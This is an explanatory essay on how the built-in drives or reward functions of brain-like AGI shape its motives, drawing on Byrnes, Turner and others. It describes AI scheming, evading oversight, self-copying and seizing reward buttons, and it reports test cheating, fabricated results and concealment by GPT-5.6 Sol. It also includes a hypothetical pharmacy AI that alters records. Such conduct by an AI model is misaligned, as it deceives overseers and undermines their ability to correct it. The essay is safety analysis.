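# Designing the motivations of artificial brains: how built-in drives could make them human-like or alien

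## What built-in drives are and what a designer would be choosing

A built-in drive is a source of reward or punishment that a creature does not have to learn. Neuroscientists also use the terms "innate drive" and "primary reward". Pain is bad from the first day of life, and food is good to a hungry animal that has never eaten before. Genes determine these drives in animals. The designer of a machine that learns from reward chooses them by writing a reward function, a rule that turns what is happening, or what the machine is thinking, into a signal that counts as good or bad.

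Brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is hypothetical software that could learn and do more or less anything a capable person can do by thinking, using the human brain's own methods of learning and planning. Much of the theory of what would motivate it comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety at the Astera Institute (*The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*). His *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* describes the designer's problem as a slot in the source code where programmers can put any reward function they like. Everything the machine later wants will come from that function, directly or indirectly, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write one that would make the machine care whether people live or die.

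### Sweetness and the pastry chef

A pastry chef found sugar rewarding before she could speak, without being taught. Her wish to own a shop with her name over the door, however, depends on concepts such as rent, reputation and croissant, and no gene refers to any of them. She came to want the shop because, over many years, baking kept leading to things she already found good: sweetness, warmth, her grandmother's delight and, later, a wage.

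Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, illustrates the same distinction with the wish to get out of debt, an explicit goal that grows out of both innate drives and learned content. He also warns that an "altruism-related drive" is some innate circuit that helps to explain why people sometimes find kind acts attractive, not the dictionary idea of altruism sitting somewhere in the brain. We shouldn't expect one circuit for each English word.

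The designer of an artificial brain chooses drives as basic as the human liking for sugar. Careers develop later, from drives and life experience together, so people who share a liking for sugar can become pastry chefs, dentists or insurance clerks.

### Two subsystems

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns from scratch, and a steering subsystem, which does not. He places the drives in the steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem, deep structures whose wiring the genes largely set in advance. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume. It contains the cortex (the folded outer sheet that handles perception, language and planning), the hippocampus, the amygdala, the cerebellum and the striatum (a structure under the cortex with a large role in learning from reward).

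Some of the steering subsystem's functions involve no learning. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that responds to an expanding dark shape overhead and connects directly to a circuit for running away. This makes sense because one mistake with a hawk is fatal. Other steering circuits send signals to the learning subsystem, and the most important signal is reward. According to Byrnes, the cortexes of squirrels and people run vaguely similar learning algorithms, but squirrels end up burying nuts and people caring about status because different things trigger reward in each. He admits this is oversimplified.

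The steering subsystem also needs its own sensory processing. For vision it has the superior colliculus, a brainstem area that works alongside the visual cortex. The mouse's alarm response to hawks could not depend on the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its patterns from visual input, and genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent a hawk. This difficulty, called the symbol grounding problem, is much worse for a learned concept like "my friend is happy", and any account of social drives needs a solution to it.

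All of this depends on the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, which Byrnes (2026) defends in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*. This claim is narrower than the old idea of the blank slate, because the genes still supply a learning algorithm, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each region learns. He argues that they don't supply content, so at first the cortex's signals help the animal no more often than chance would. The claim also doesn't put nurture over nature. For example, a bird's brainstem might innately tell good song from bad but contain no instructions for singing. The bird could learn its song from scratch by trial and error, and the result would still count as instinct.

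The evidence varies in quality. Byrnes cites Morton and Johnson, who concluded in 1991 that structures below the cortex mainly control what newborns do, and Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. But Byrnes acknowledges that infant studies are hard to interpret. A three-month-old has been awake for about four million seconds, so behavior that looks innate may have been learned. Specialists have also disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue or stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights.

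Anatomy also suggests that the cortex and cerebellum learn their functions. The cortex has a broadly similar structure throughout, yet different patches of it handle vision, speech and planning. A single learning algorithm with different inputs would explain this, though opinions differ on whether the cortex is as uniform as Byrnes believes. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, which mix incoming signals in combinations that look random up close. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection. If the mixing is random, the circuits downstream must learn before they can do anything useful with the result.

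Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, cites this finding in his essay for Asterisk. We would expect this pattern if innate detail is concentrated in those regions, but it does not show that the cortex starts out useless.

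Most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, hold instead that the brain contains evolved modules for particular kinds of thinking. Others propose "evolutionary pretraining", the idea that the cortex resembles a neural network that has already had useful training before birth. Byrnes says he is confident in learning from scratch mainly because he has spent years explaining facts about the brain under that assumption without hitting a dead end. His experience gives him good reason to believe it, but is weaker evidence for everyone else. The dispute matters for design because a cortex full of evolved social knowledge would give any faithful copy some human character, whether or not anyone had chosen it. If Byrnes is right, the copy would have a way of learning but no motives.

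### How reward turns into wanting

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet invented in software. Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. "Model-based" means the agent also builds a model of the world and uses it to judge plans before acting on them.

The central quantity is learned value. Write V(s) for the agent's present estimate of how much reward lies ahead when it is in situation s. When the agent moves from s to a new situation s′ and receives a reward r on the way, it can compare what it expected with what it got:

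δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The symbol δ is the prediction error. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than reward now. The agent raises V(s) a little when δ is positive, meaning that things turned out better than V(s) implied, and lowers it when δ is negative. The new V(s) is the old V(s) plus α times δ, where α is a learning rate that scales the change. Researchers have found that some dopamine neurons respond in close parallel to this kind of error. Marblestone recalls in Asterisk that this finding did much to establish reinforcement learning as a framework.

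In an example with made-up numbers, a tray in the oven has a value of 5 for the future pastry chef, a warm pastry on the counter has a value of 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. When the timer rings, she takes the tray out. She has not tasted anything yet, so r is 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5 = 4, and the value of a tray in the oven rises from 5 to 5.4. If the batch had burned and been worth nothing, the error would have been −5 and the value would have dropped to 4.5.

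Then she eats the pastry. The reward is 12 and the empty plate is worth 0, so the error is 12 − 10 = 2, and a warm pastry is now worth 10.2. With the next batch, the oven's value rises again because the error is 0.9 × 10.2 − 5.4 = 3.78. Sugar is the only built-in reward in this example, but value has moved back from the sugar to the pastry and from the pastry to the oven. Over twenty years, and with many other rewards, some of that value reaches the lease on a shop.

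So far she has learned only from what has happened to her, but her model also lets her plan. At eighteen she imagines an apprenticeship in a bakery and a place on an accountancy course, and follows each forward in her head. If the imagined bakery future has a value of 8 to her and the accountancy future a value of 6, she picks the bakery. Accountancy might have brought her more reward over a lifetime, but that doesn't affect her choice because her current V does not reflect it. Planning algorithms differ in how far they look ahead and whether they add up predicted rewards along the way, but they all judge plans by the agent's current V.

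Oddly, such an agent can turn down reward. Suppose someone offers the chef a pill that would make chalk taste better to her than any cake. She could then have as much pleasure as she liked for very little money. But she judges the offer by her current values, and a life of eating chalk looks dismal to her, so she refuses. The designer therefore writes the reward function but not the agent's wants, which form as it learns.

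Byrnes concedes in the discussion under *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025) that it is "definitely controversial" whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, though he thinks much of the disagreement is over how broadly to define the term. A single V is also a simplification. In *intro to brain like agi safety series just finished*, Byrnes expects a brain-like machine to have a value function with several dimensions.

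### Why intelligence leaves the drives open

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Byrnes says that if someone swapped the two signs, the same algorithm with the same training would become superhuman at losing, which takes its own skill in a game like Reversi. He adds that MuZero, a related program that also learns its own model of the game, would make random moves forever if its reward were fixed at zero, because there would be nothing for it to get better at.

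People are a better test than board games, which are a long way from general intelligence. Byrnes points to high-functioning sociopaths, who may understand language, science and other people perfectly well, and can explain what honour requires without caring about it. He also mentions a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala and largely lacks negative social emotions, but whose general intelligence is intact. These cases show that intelligence survives large changes in the social drives, but not quite that it would survive without any, since sociopaths, by Byrnes's own account, retain some social drives and would rather manipulate people than toys. His evidence about sociopaths also rests partly on a couple of personal acquaintances.

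He concludes that only a few drives are likely to be necessary. Curiosity is the main candidate, perhaps along with a drive to pay attention to faces and speech. He suspects that even curiosity matters only early on, before the machine knows enough to seek out information for practical reasons. The other human drives, such as compassion, guilt, hunger, awe and the fear of spiders, seem optional. A designer could also choose from an unlimited number of drives that no animal has ever had, such as a reward whenever a certain bank balance goes up.

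The alien drives are also the easy ones to write. A programmer can code a reward for a bank balance in an afternoon, but nobody knows in detail how the brain produces compassion. So Byrnes expects developers to use the easy drives by default, get good results while their machines are still weak, and notice the problems only later. He has no experiment to support this forecast, but it fits ordinary practice in the field reasonably well.

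Instrumental convergence is the problem that very different goals call for the same means. A machine whose goal is a larger bank balance next year has a reason to stay switched on until then, to gather money and computing power, and to stop people from changing its goal. A machine whose goal is a better solar cell has similar reasons, and neither machine has to dislike anybody to act on them.

Byrnes applies the argument only to consequentialist desires, meaning desires about how the future turns out, especially weeks or months from now, when gaining power has had time to help. He thinks a machine without such desires would accomplish little, since "it's hard to get things done except by wanting things to get done", and would lose out to a less cautious competitor's product. But he also rejects the view that a powerful machine must care only about outcomes. People care about other things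 too, and a designer might hope for a similar mixture in a machine.

### Hawkins's objection

Jeff Hawkins accepts most of this picture of the brain but draws the opposite conclusion from it. He founded the research company Numenta and, according to Dementia Researcher, is its chief scientist. His 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* is about the neocortex, the larger and evolutionarily newer part of the cortex. Byrnes told Shapira that hearing Hawkins on a podcast first drew him into neuroscience.

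In Byrnes's retelling of the objection, which he admits may be "a bit mean", the neocortex learns a model of the world, and a model has no more goals than a map does. On this view, greed, aggression and the urge to survive come from the older parts of the brain, and Hawkins wants to copy only the neocortex. A machine built on his plan would have intelligence without the dangerous urges, so there would be little to fear.

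Byrnes agrees with nearly every step of Hawkins's argument. A cortex with nothing attached would be harmless, for the same reason that MuZero with zero reward is harmless. But it would also be useless, so nobody will stop there. Hawkins too expects the finished machine to have something that sets its goals. The machine's safety then depends on that part, which Hawkins says least about, and can't be inferred from the safety of the cortex alone.

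Hawkins and Byrnes also disagree about where noble motives come from. Hawkins writes that "we", the intelligent selves in the neocortex, imagine a better future while an "ignorant brute", the old brain, threatens to spoil it. But if the neocortex has no goals or values of its own, as he says elsewhere in the book, it cannot be the source of the longing for a better future. Byrnes holds that the noble motives grow out of the steering subsystem, just as hunger does. I expect an evolutionary psychologist would dispute this, but it works as a reply to Hawkins because he already accepts that the neocortex has no goals of its own.

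The objection is right that a designer doesn't have to copy human greed or rage, and leaving them out is surely wise. But the designer still has to choose some other drive, and even a drive to increase a bank balance, which involves neither greed nor rage, can lead to the same scramble for resources.

### A neglected subject, and whether it will matter

Marblestone thinks the neglect goes well beyond Hawkins. In Asterisk, he writes that modern AI rests on architectures, learning rules and training signals, and that researchers have largely mastered the first two but left training signals "deeply underexplored". In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, he told Patel his personal hunch that evolution may have built many specific signals for different brain areas, which switch on at different stages of development. Machine learning, he said, prefers one mathematically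 simple target, such as predicting the next word. Patel asked whether the brain's advantage might instead lie in how it represents what it sees and hears. Marblestone agreed that it might, and the two possibilities are hard to separate because so little is known about the cortex.

Byrnes is concerned more with safety than with learning speed. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He wants a field of reward function design that would study how the human reward function leads to compassion and norm-following, when it does, and what code might achieve something similar. To show the difficulty, he gives the example of punishing a machine for lying, which sounds wise but in practice is the same as punishing it for getting caught lying, which sounds foolish. The two are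 the same because the machine is punished only when someone notices the lie.

Whether such a field would be useful in practice depends on which kind of AI reaches general intelligence. Engineers build today's large language models differently, first training them to predict enormous amounts of human text and then adjusting them, increasingly by reinforcement learning. Byrnes holds that these models' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people, which he thinks explains both why they mostly follow instructions in a common-sense way and why they will stall. His evidence at the start of 2026 was that no language model could found a company and build it up over years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help, but such evidence dates quickly. Many researchers think that large enough language models will not need to learn the way a brain does. Marblestone grants in Asterisk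 that if they are right, Byrnes's theory has little bearing on AI safety. A commenter on Byrnes's 2025 essay takes a middle position, arguing that as reinforcement learning makes up more of language models' training, their developers also face the question of what to reward.

Going into 2026, a small, varied group of people is working towards brain-like designs. Hawkins has his programme for the neocortex. Byrnes names Yann LeCun, Rich Sutton and David Silver as prominent researchers who, like him, expect the field to return to agents that learn from reward, and he faults all three for giving the reward function too little thought. These three are not copying the brain part by part, but Marblestone thinks LeCun's proposal overlaps a good deal with Byrnes's picture of the brain. Byrnes's employer, the Astera Institute, has started a neuroscience project on the ideas of Doris Tsao. Marblestone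 described it to Patel as a way to build vision systems that need less training because they start with a built-in assumption that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. Byrnes works on the drives and would rather that everyone stopped trying to reverse-engineer the learning algorithms until the safety work has caught up. He guesses that a superintelligent brain-like machine is 5 to 25 years away, though he is unsure of both ends of that range.

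### The pharmacy case

The following case, invented for this report, will help in comparing designs. An artificial brain runs a hospital pharmacy. While reviewing last week's records, it finds that it made a dosing error. The patient is unharmed, and the brain knows that nobody else has noticed or ever will. It can report the error or alter the record to hide it.

The brain compares the two plans as the chef compared her two careers. In its model of the world, reporting the error leads to an awkward conversation, a review of procedures, perhaps tighter limits on its own work, and some chance that a later patient avoids the same mistake. Changing the record leads to a clean file and an uneventful week. Even a completely accurate model doesn't settle the choice, which depends on how much the brain values each outcome. Those values depend on its drives and on what it has learned under them.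 The brain may know the hospital's rules and exactly what a conscientious pharmacist would do, yet not be motivated to do it, much as the sociopath can pass a quiz on honour without caring about it.

The example rules out exposure because, in most real hospitals, fear of it would be enough to make a calculating machine behave well, and an observer could not tell that machine from one that cared about patients or honesty. If the brain reports the error even though no one would find out, then something about reporting must be good to it, or something about hiding must be bad.

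## A brain rewarded for a score or a button press

The simplest drive to program is a drive to increase a number. The number could be the score in a video game, a sensor's count of paperclips at the end of a production line, or how many times an overseer presses a button because they like what the machine is doing. A drive of this kind could be an artificial brain's only source of good and bad.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, calls these behaviourist rewards, because they depend only on the machine's visible behaviour and the state of the world, not on what the machine is thinking. He takes the name from behaviourism, a school of psychology that, roughly speaking, studied only outward behaviour and refused to discuss thoughts. Almost every reward function in the technical literature fits the definition. So does the usual way of making language models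 polite, in which a second program, trained on examples of good and bad answers, scores the model's text. The exceptions include rewards for curiosity and, Byrnes thinks, the human social drives.

He argues that a brain-like AGI with a behaviourist reward will eventually scheme, meaning that it will pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to escape control or do something terrible. He defines scheming by what the machine would like to do, so a machine that behaves well forever because it never finds such a chance is still scheming.

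### A button on the wall

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes supposes that engineers connect the reward function to a physical button and let the machine watch by video as someone presses it. After a few presses the machine wants more, much as a person does after a few doses of an addictive drug. The machine sees the press just before every reward, so it easily learns to value the press. The engineers would have to start this once the machine understands the world fairly well, and they would have to weaken or switch off any competing drives.

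An owner could get a lot of work out of a machine motivated by a button press. In Byrnes's example, the owner gives it an account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button if she can later withdraw $1 billion from that account. She will wait a year after the withdrawal before pressing it, while lawyers and accountants look for anything illegal or underhand. She doesn't need special skill at supervising AI, and the machine doesn't need to care about her.

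Byrnes still calls this a terrible plan. The machine wants someone to press the button, and pleasing its owner is only one way to bring that about. Once it can seize the button or brainwash her, it has a more reliable way, and a reason to get rid of anyone who might disconnect the wire. He can't say exactly what it would do next, but it might force people to press the button all day, build a robot to press it, or make more buttons. Its choice would depend on values it learned before it had any power, and it is hard to predict how those values will extend to a situation so unlike the ones that formed them.

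The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a more secure version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Byrnes quotes. Operators would reward the AI with secret number keys, which they could destroy if it tried to steal them. The first key would supply 99% of all the satisfaction the AI could ever have, the second 99% of what remained, and so on, so the AI would have little to gain from a long-term plot. If rebelling carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next key and cooperating carried less than 1%, the AI would cooperate. But Bostrom saw that the AI might not trust its operators to hand over the keys, and could decide that stealing them was safer. Byrnes adds that nobody now knows how to give an AI such a precise goal, and he thinks the keys would be only slightly better than a button.

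A developer might hope to use the button just long enough to have the machine invent something safer. Two copies of the machine could debate each proposed plan, and a judge would press the winner's button. Byrnes doesn't think the idea is crazy, but both copies would want control of the buttons, which would give them a reason to work together against the judge.

### The secret button

In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes (2025) imagines an overseer who secretly presses a button whenever she notices her robot following rules. Hiding the button removes the most obvious temptation, but Byrnes expects the robot to form a "desire to be noticed following the rules", with a sociopathic undercurrent, rather than the hoped-for pride in following them.

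The learning rule from the previous section shows how this could happen. Suppose a kitchen robot should wash the knife after cutting raw chicken. To use made-up numbers, a button press is worth 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and the robot initially gives washing a value of 0.5 whether or not anyone is there. When the overseer is in the room, she sees the robot wash the knife and presses the button. The error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the value of washing in her presence rises to 0.55. When she is out, there is no press, so the error is −0.5 and the value of washing alone falls to 0.45. After a hundred washes in each situation, the first value is very close to 1 and the second very close to 0. Because washing takes time, the robot stops doing it when alone.

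A less perceptive robot might be safer here. If it couldn't tell whether the overseer was present, it would learn one intermediate value for both cases and might wash every knife.

Pride would require a different kind of reward. A proud cook feels good about being someone who washes the knife, even when she is alone in the kitchen. The robot's reward function has no access to its thoughts, so thinking well of itself produces no reward. It may still approve of its own desires, but only because of their results. The main effect of wanting something is getting it, so a robot that likes what happens when people notice its obedience will also be glad that it wants them to notice. Byrnes attributes human pride to a separate drive that responds to thoughts about how the people we admire would see us.

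Parents also see only part of what their children do, yet many children grow up to be honest when alone. Byrnes would attribute the difference to innate social drives. The robot example will be less convincing to someone who thinks a conscience grows out of general learning, and it can't be tested yet because nobody has a brain-like robot.

### From avoiding notice to indifference

Byrnes extends his reasoning about kitchen knives to taking over the world. A machine can learn to dislike breaking rules only by sometimes breaking them and being punished, and no overseer catches every breach. So "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" always matches the rewards the machine receives, while "follow the rules" matches them only some of the time. The early breaches may be trivial, such as failing to mention something barely worth mentioning, but they gradually progress to hiding evidence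 of what it has done.

The machine then generalises. Byrnes compares it to a small child who gets a thrill from climbing a playground frame and says he'd like to go to outer space. His parents can easily keep him out of space, but to keep him from wanting to go, they would have had to stop him from ever climbing anything. Similarly, a machine that has enjoyed getting away with small things may want to get away with a large one, such as copying itself onto the internet to gather money and power.

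Such a copy would help the machine earn nearly any behaviourist reward. If the machine wants a high score in a game, the copy can buy computing power and hack back into the laboratory. If it wants to write a great scientific paper, the copy can run experiments and hire ghostwriters. Nothing in the reward function refers to how anyone feels, so people matter to the machine only as means or obstacles, even though it doesn't hate them.

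Byrnes recommends traps, such as staged chances to escape, as a way to check on the machine, but not as a way to give it better desires. Engineers could punish the machine each time it tried to escape, but he argues that it would learn which escapes fail and still want to get out. He compares it to a prisoner whom the guards have caught and harshly punished several times. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the front door open, the prisoner won't sit in his cell waiting for the police.

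Another reply is that learning algorithms are biased toward simple rules, and "follow the rules" is simpler than a version with an exception. But Byrnes points out that existing programs already learn that touching the ghosts in Pac-Man is bad except when they turn blue. Simplicity could decide between rules that fit the machine's experience equally well, but here that experience includes being rewarded for the exception.

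Better supervision is harder to dismiss. Byrnes cites the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who hopes to use reward functions that get smarter along with the machine. Byrnes replies that even very good AI assistants helping with supervision will miss something. Rohin, a commenter whose criticisms led Byrnes to revise the essay, objected that the assistants don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the machine can't systematically exploit them. He also argued that if each reward depends only on a limited stretch of past actions, the machine would learn to plot only if the plot brought reward within that stretch. Byrnes answered that people make plans far longer than any experience they have had, giving the example of his ten-year-old son, who is pursuing a thirty-year career plan.

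A third commenter suggests having the reward function estimate its own uncertainty and subtract, say, five standard deviations from its best guess. Strange plans would then score badly until the machine had found a safe way to learn more about them. This might well discourage such plans, but it would do less about a breach that the machine had hidden well, because the breach would look like normal behavior.

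Byrnes is more certain of this argument than others should be. He concedes that its simple form is not conclusive, since training often fails to find the strategy that would earn the most reward. In a longer piece from February 2025, *Self-dialogue: Do behaviorist rewards make scheming AGIs?*, he admitted that he had long felt confused about the question. He also partly agrees with a reader's concern that imperfect rewards based on a machine's thoughts may have the same problem, because the machine might learn to fake its thoughts too.

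### Would anyone build a paperclip drive?

This matters only if someone would give a machine such an inhuman drive. Byrnes argued about that with another commenter on LessWrong, an internet forum where people discuss AI safety. Byrnes thought a machine could have a drive to make paperclips as basic as our drive to avoid pain, and that people would probably build machines with comparably strange drives unless the field worked hard to prevent it.

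His opponent thought this unlikely, because such drives are of little use. A reward for points barely works even in Atari games, and fails in some. A machine in a more complicated world would need a general drive to explore and to gain influence over what happens. The commenter believed this drive also explains most of what people do. The machine's longer-term goals would come from human culture, which it would absorb as we do. On this view, even a machine with odd basic drives would usually end up with goals within the wide human range.

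Byrnes agreed that curiosity is needed, but said developers want a machine that does something in particular. He gave the example of Alice, who wants to be rich and writes a reward function that adds curiosity to increases in her bank balance. The commenter called this "pretty obviously disastrous", since a machine more capable than Alice would do best by taking over the account. Byrnes replied that this was obvious to the two of them, but somebody would probably still try it.

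The commenter's best point was that a paperclip drive is hard to build. Paperclips, unlike a bank balance, are physical objects, and a machine rewarded by a sensor might learn to care about the sensor or about power instead. He thought that making a powerful machine pursue paperclips reliably would be about as hard as making it pursue human welfare. Byrnes expected that people could manage it eventually, with enough trial and error. If the commenter is right, we should worry less about a universe full of paperclips but almost as much about the machine, because he also expected that failed attempts would produce a machine that seeks power for its own sake.

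### Does reward become the goal?

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reward changes an agent without automatically becoming what the agent wants, contrary to what many stories about reward assume. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and enjoy the first bite. The reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". It would strengthen thoughts about reward only if you had been having them.

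He applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in the bin. The presses build up habits of spotting, picking up and throwing away rubbish. Later the robot works out what the button does and considers pressing it. Pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor. The robot declines because it cares about clearing up rubbish, just as the pastry chef refused the chalk pill. Turner recommends keeping the button away from the robot until it can understand how pressing it would change it, as one would keep cocaine away from a baby.

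Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly after each reward and have no model of the world to plan with. A brain-like AGI would have such a model. Turner had also looked at a few model-based designs and thought the main lessons applied to them too, but he expected the design to affect which values an agent developed.

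Byrnes and Turner disagree less than their titles suggest. Both think an agent judges the future by values it has already learned. Byrnes's machine craves the button because its engineers had it watch the button each time the reward arrived, whereas Turner's robot was thinking about rubbish when it was rewarded. If the button is secret, Byrnes doesn't expect the robot to crave it either. He expects the robot to want whatever the overseer actually rewards, even if that is obedience only while she is watching, and Turner's argument doesn't rule that out.

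Byrnes and Turner differ more over what happens later. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes argues that continued learning keeps reshaping a machine's motives to predict reward more accurately, until they fit the reward function so closely that the machine exploits its mistakes. Turner expects an intelligent agent to protect the values it formed early. Whether it does depends partly on how soon it understands its own training and how much say it has in what happens to it afterwards.

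In academic slides from 2026, De Font Reaulx treats reward signals as evidence about an underlying value that the agent is trying to estimate. For example, someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories, even without another taste. An agent built on this principle would have reason to distrust a reward it produced by pressing the button itself, though its designer would still have to decide what the underlying value was.

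Few creatures spend every spare minute gathering resources. A dog that has eaten enough stops looking for food, and people with enough money often spend their evenings watching television. So a designer might give a machine drives that switch off, for example by rewarding only the first thousand paperclips each day.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-motivated AI to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer only when obeying looks like the best way to get food. If the trainer can't see it, or there is food on the floor, hunger makes it less obedient. A machine that had already had enough reward would have a bit less reason to cheat for more. But a machine that wants a thousand paperclips every day still has a reason to protect the factory from anyone who might close it. Animals also have many competing drives. When a reader objected that drug addicts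 often want to stop wanting the drug, Byrnes replied that their other drives explain this, and that the button plan switches such drives off. We therefore can't infer much from the moderation of animals about a brain that wants only one thing.

### Cheating on tests in 2026

The closest current evidence comes from language models, which developers increasingly train by reinforcement on tasks that a program can mark. In June 2026 METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

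METR was trying to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on what to do with the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
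| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Its tests also include few long tasks, and only five of the 228 are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

The model also misbehaved outside METR's tests. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cites OpenAI's own safety document, for which OpenAI reran real coding tasks from its employees. In about 1 in 400 of these tasks, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as making up research results or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services. OpenAI attributed this to the model being too eager to finish the task and reading its instructions too loosely.

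These results fit the idea that rewarding a model for its score makes it care about the score, but they don't establish it. A model that extracts the answer may want the reward, to pass the test, or to be finished, and it would behave the same way in each case. Turner distinguishes these cases and says that developers have seen almost only the exploitation of badly specified tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains that the question is hard to settle because different motives can produce the behaviour that training favours. Some people expect AIs to pursue reward itself, some expect a patchwork of habits, and others expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and all three are compatible with that behaviour. *Fitness-Seekers*, from Redwood Research, reports early signs of motives resembling reward-seeking.

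The comparison with a brain-like AGI is also loose, since language models start from human text. METR thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often the models cheat. Byrnes doesn't count the lies of an earlier OpenAI model, o3, as an example of what he fears, because they were obvious and developers know how to train away obvious faults. He does worry that more reinforcement learning will gradually dilute the good habits that models pick up from human text.

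METR's interpretation comes closer to his argument. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly, because this showed that OpenAI could detect problems and was willing to report them. METR might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported that the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. A developer that trains away only the cheating it can see is in much the same position as the overseer in the kitchen.

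### The pharmacy case with a button

Suppose the brain that runs the hospital pharmacy has a single built-in drive, to have a button in the manager's office pressed. The manager presses it for clean records and honest reports, and she presses a second button to punish the brain for errors. Say a known error loses the brain 5 points and an honest report gains it 2. Reporting last week's dosing mistake would leave it with −3 points and altering the record would leave it with 0, so the brain alters the record.

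The manager could raise the reward for honesty to 8. Reporting a mistake would then bring 3, and the brain would confess. It would also have a reason to make more small mistakes to confess.

Turner might expect better of the brain, because if the manager had rewarded many honest reports while it was learning its job, it might have formed a habit of reporting errors and kept it even when a report could lower its reward. Byrnes would expect that habit to fade as the brain learned which errors the manager never hears about. On either account, the reward function doesn't directly include the patient. The brain can predict exactly how the wrong dose would affect her, but her suffering affects its reward only if the manager hears of it.

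## A brain driven by curiosity, control and bodily needs

Wanting a button press for its own sake is strange, but some human drives that involve no other person are more familiar. A baby shakes a rattle to find out what it does, a toddler switches a lamp on and off because she can, and both cry when they are hungry. A designer who wants more human-like motives could start with these drives, since researchers already have formulas for curiosity, control and bodily need.

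### Three formulas

The original formula for curiosity in machine learning rewards an agent for failing to predict what it will observe. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. If x is what the agent observes and x̂ is what it predicted, the reward is the distance between them:

r = ‖x − x̂‖

This differs from the pastry chef's error δ, which compared the reward she expected with the reward she got. Here, even a harmless loud bang produces a large error. After a hundred shakes, the rattle no longer surprises the agent, so the reward fades and the agent looks for something new.

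To measure control, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat an agent's actions as messages to its own future senses. Its empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information the messages could carry. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) writes it like this:

E(s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)]

Here s is the present situation, A is the action and S′ is the situation that follows. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). The first term is large when the agent could end up in many different situations. The second term is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the agent did, so subtracting it removes the part due to chance. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions.

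Homeostatic reward comes from bodily needs. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin define it as the reduction in an animal's distance from a set point, such as a healthy temperature or level of blood sugar. For a single quantity h with set point h\*, a simple version is

r = |h\* − h before| − |h\* − h after|

Suppose a robot's battery has a set point of 80%. Charging it from 50% to 70% brings a reward of 20, because the gap from the set point shrinks from 30 points to 10. Charging it from 80% to 100% brings a reward of −20, much as eating a second dinner can make a person feel ill.

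### How a wish to survive follows

An agent on a large empty grid can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. Each of these five actions leads with certainty to a different square, so the second term in the empowerment formula is zero. The first term is largest when the agent picks all five actions equally often, which gives an empowerment of log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Belikov's own example has only the four moves, which gives 2 bits.

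In a corner, two of the moves run into walls. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes the usual convention that an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, so the five actions can lead to only three squares. If the agent picked all five equally often, it would stay put three times out of five, and the entropy would be only 1.37 bits. The maximum in the formula is reached when each of the three squares is equally likely, so the empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. When each action has a certain outcome, we can therefore find an agent's empowerment by counting the futures it can reach. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) adds that an agent that maximises empowerment will head for wherever it can reach the most futures.

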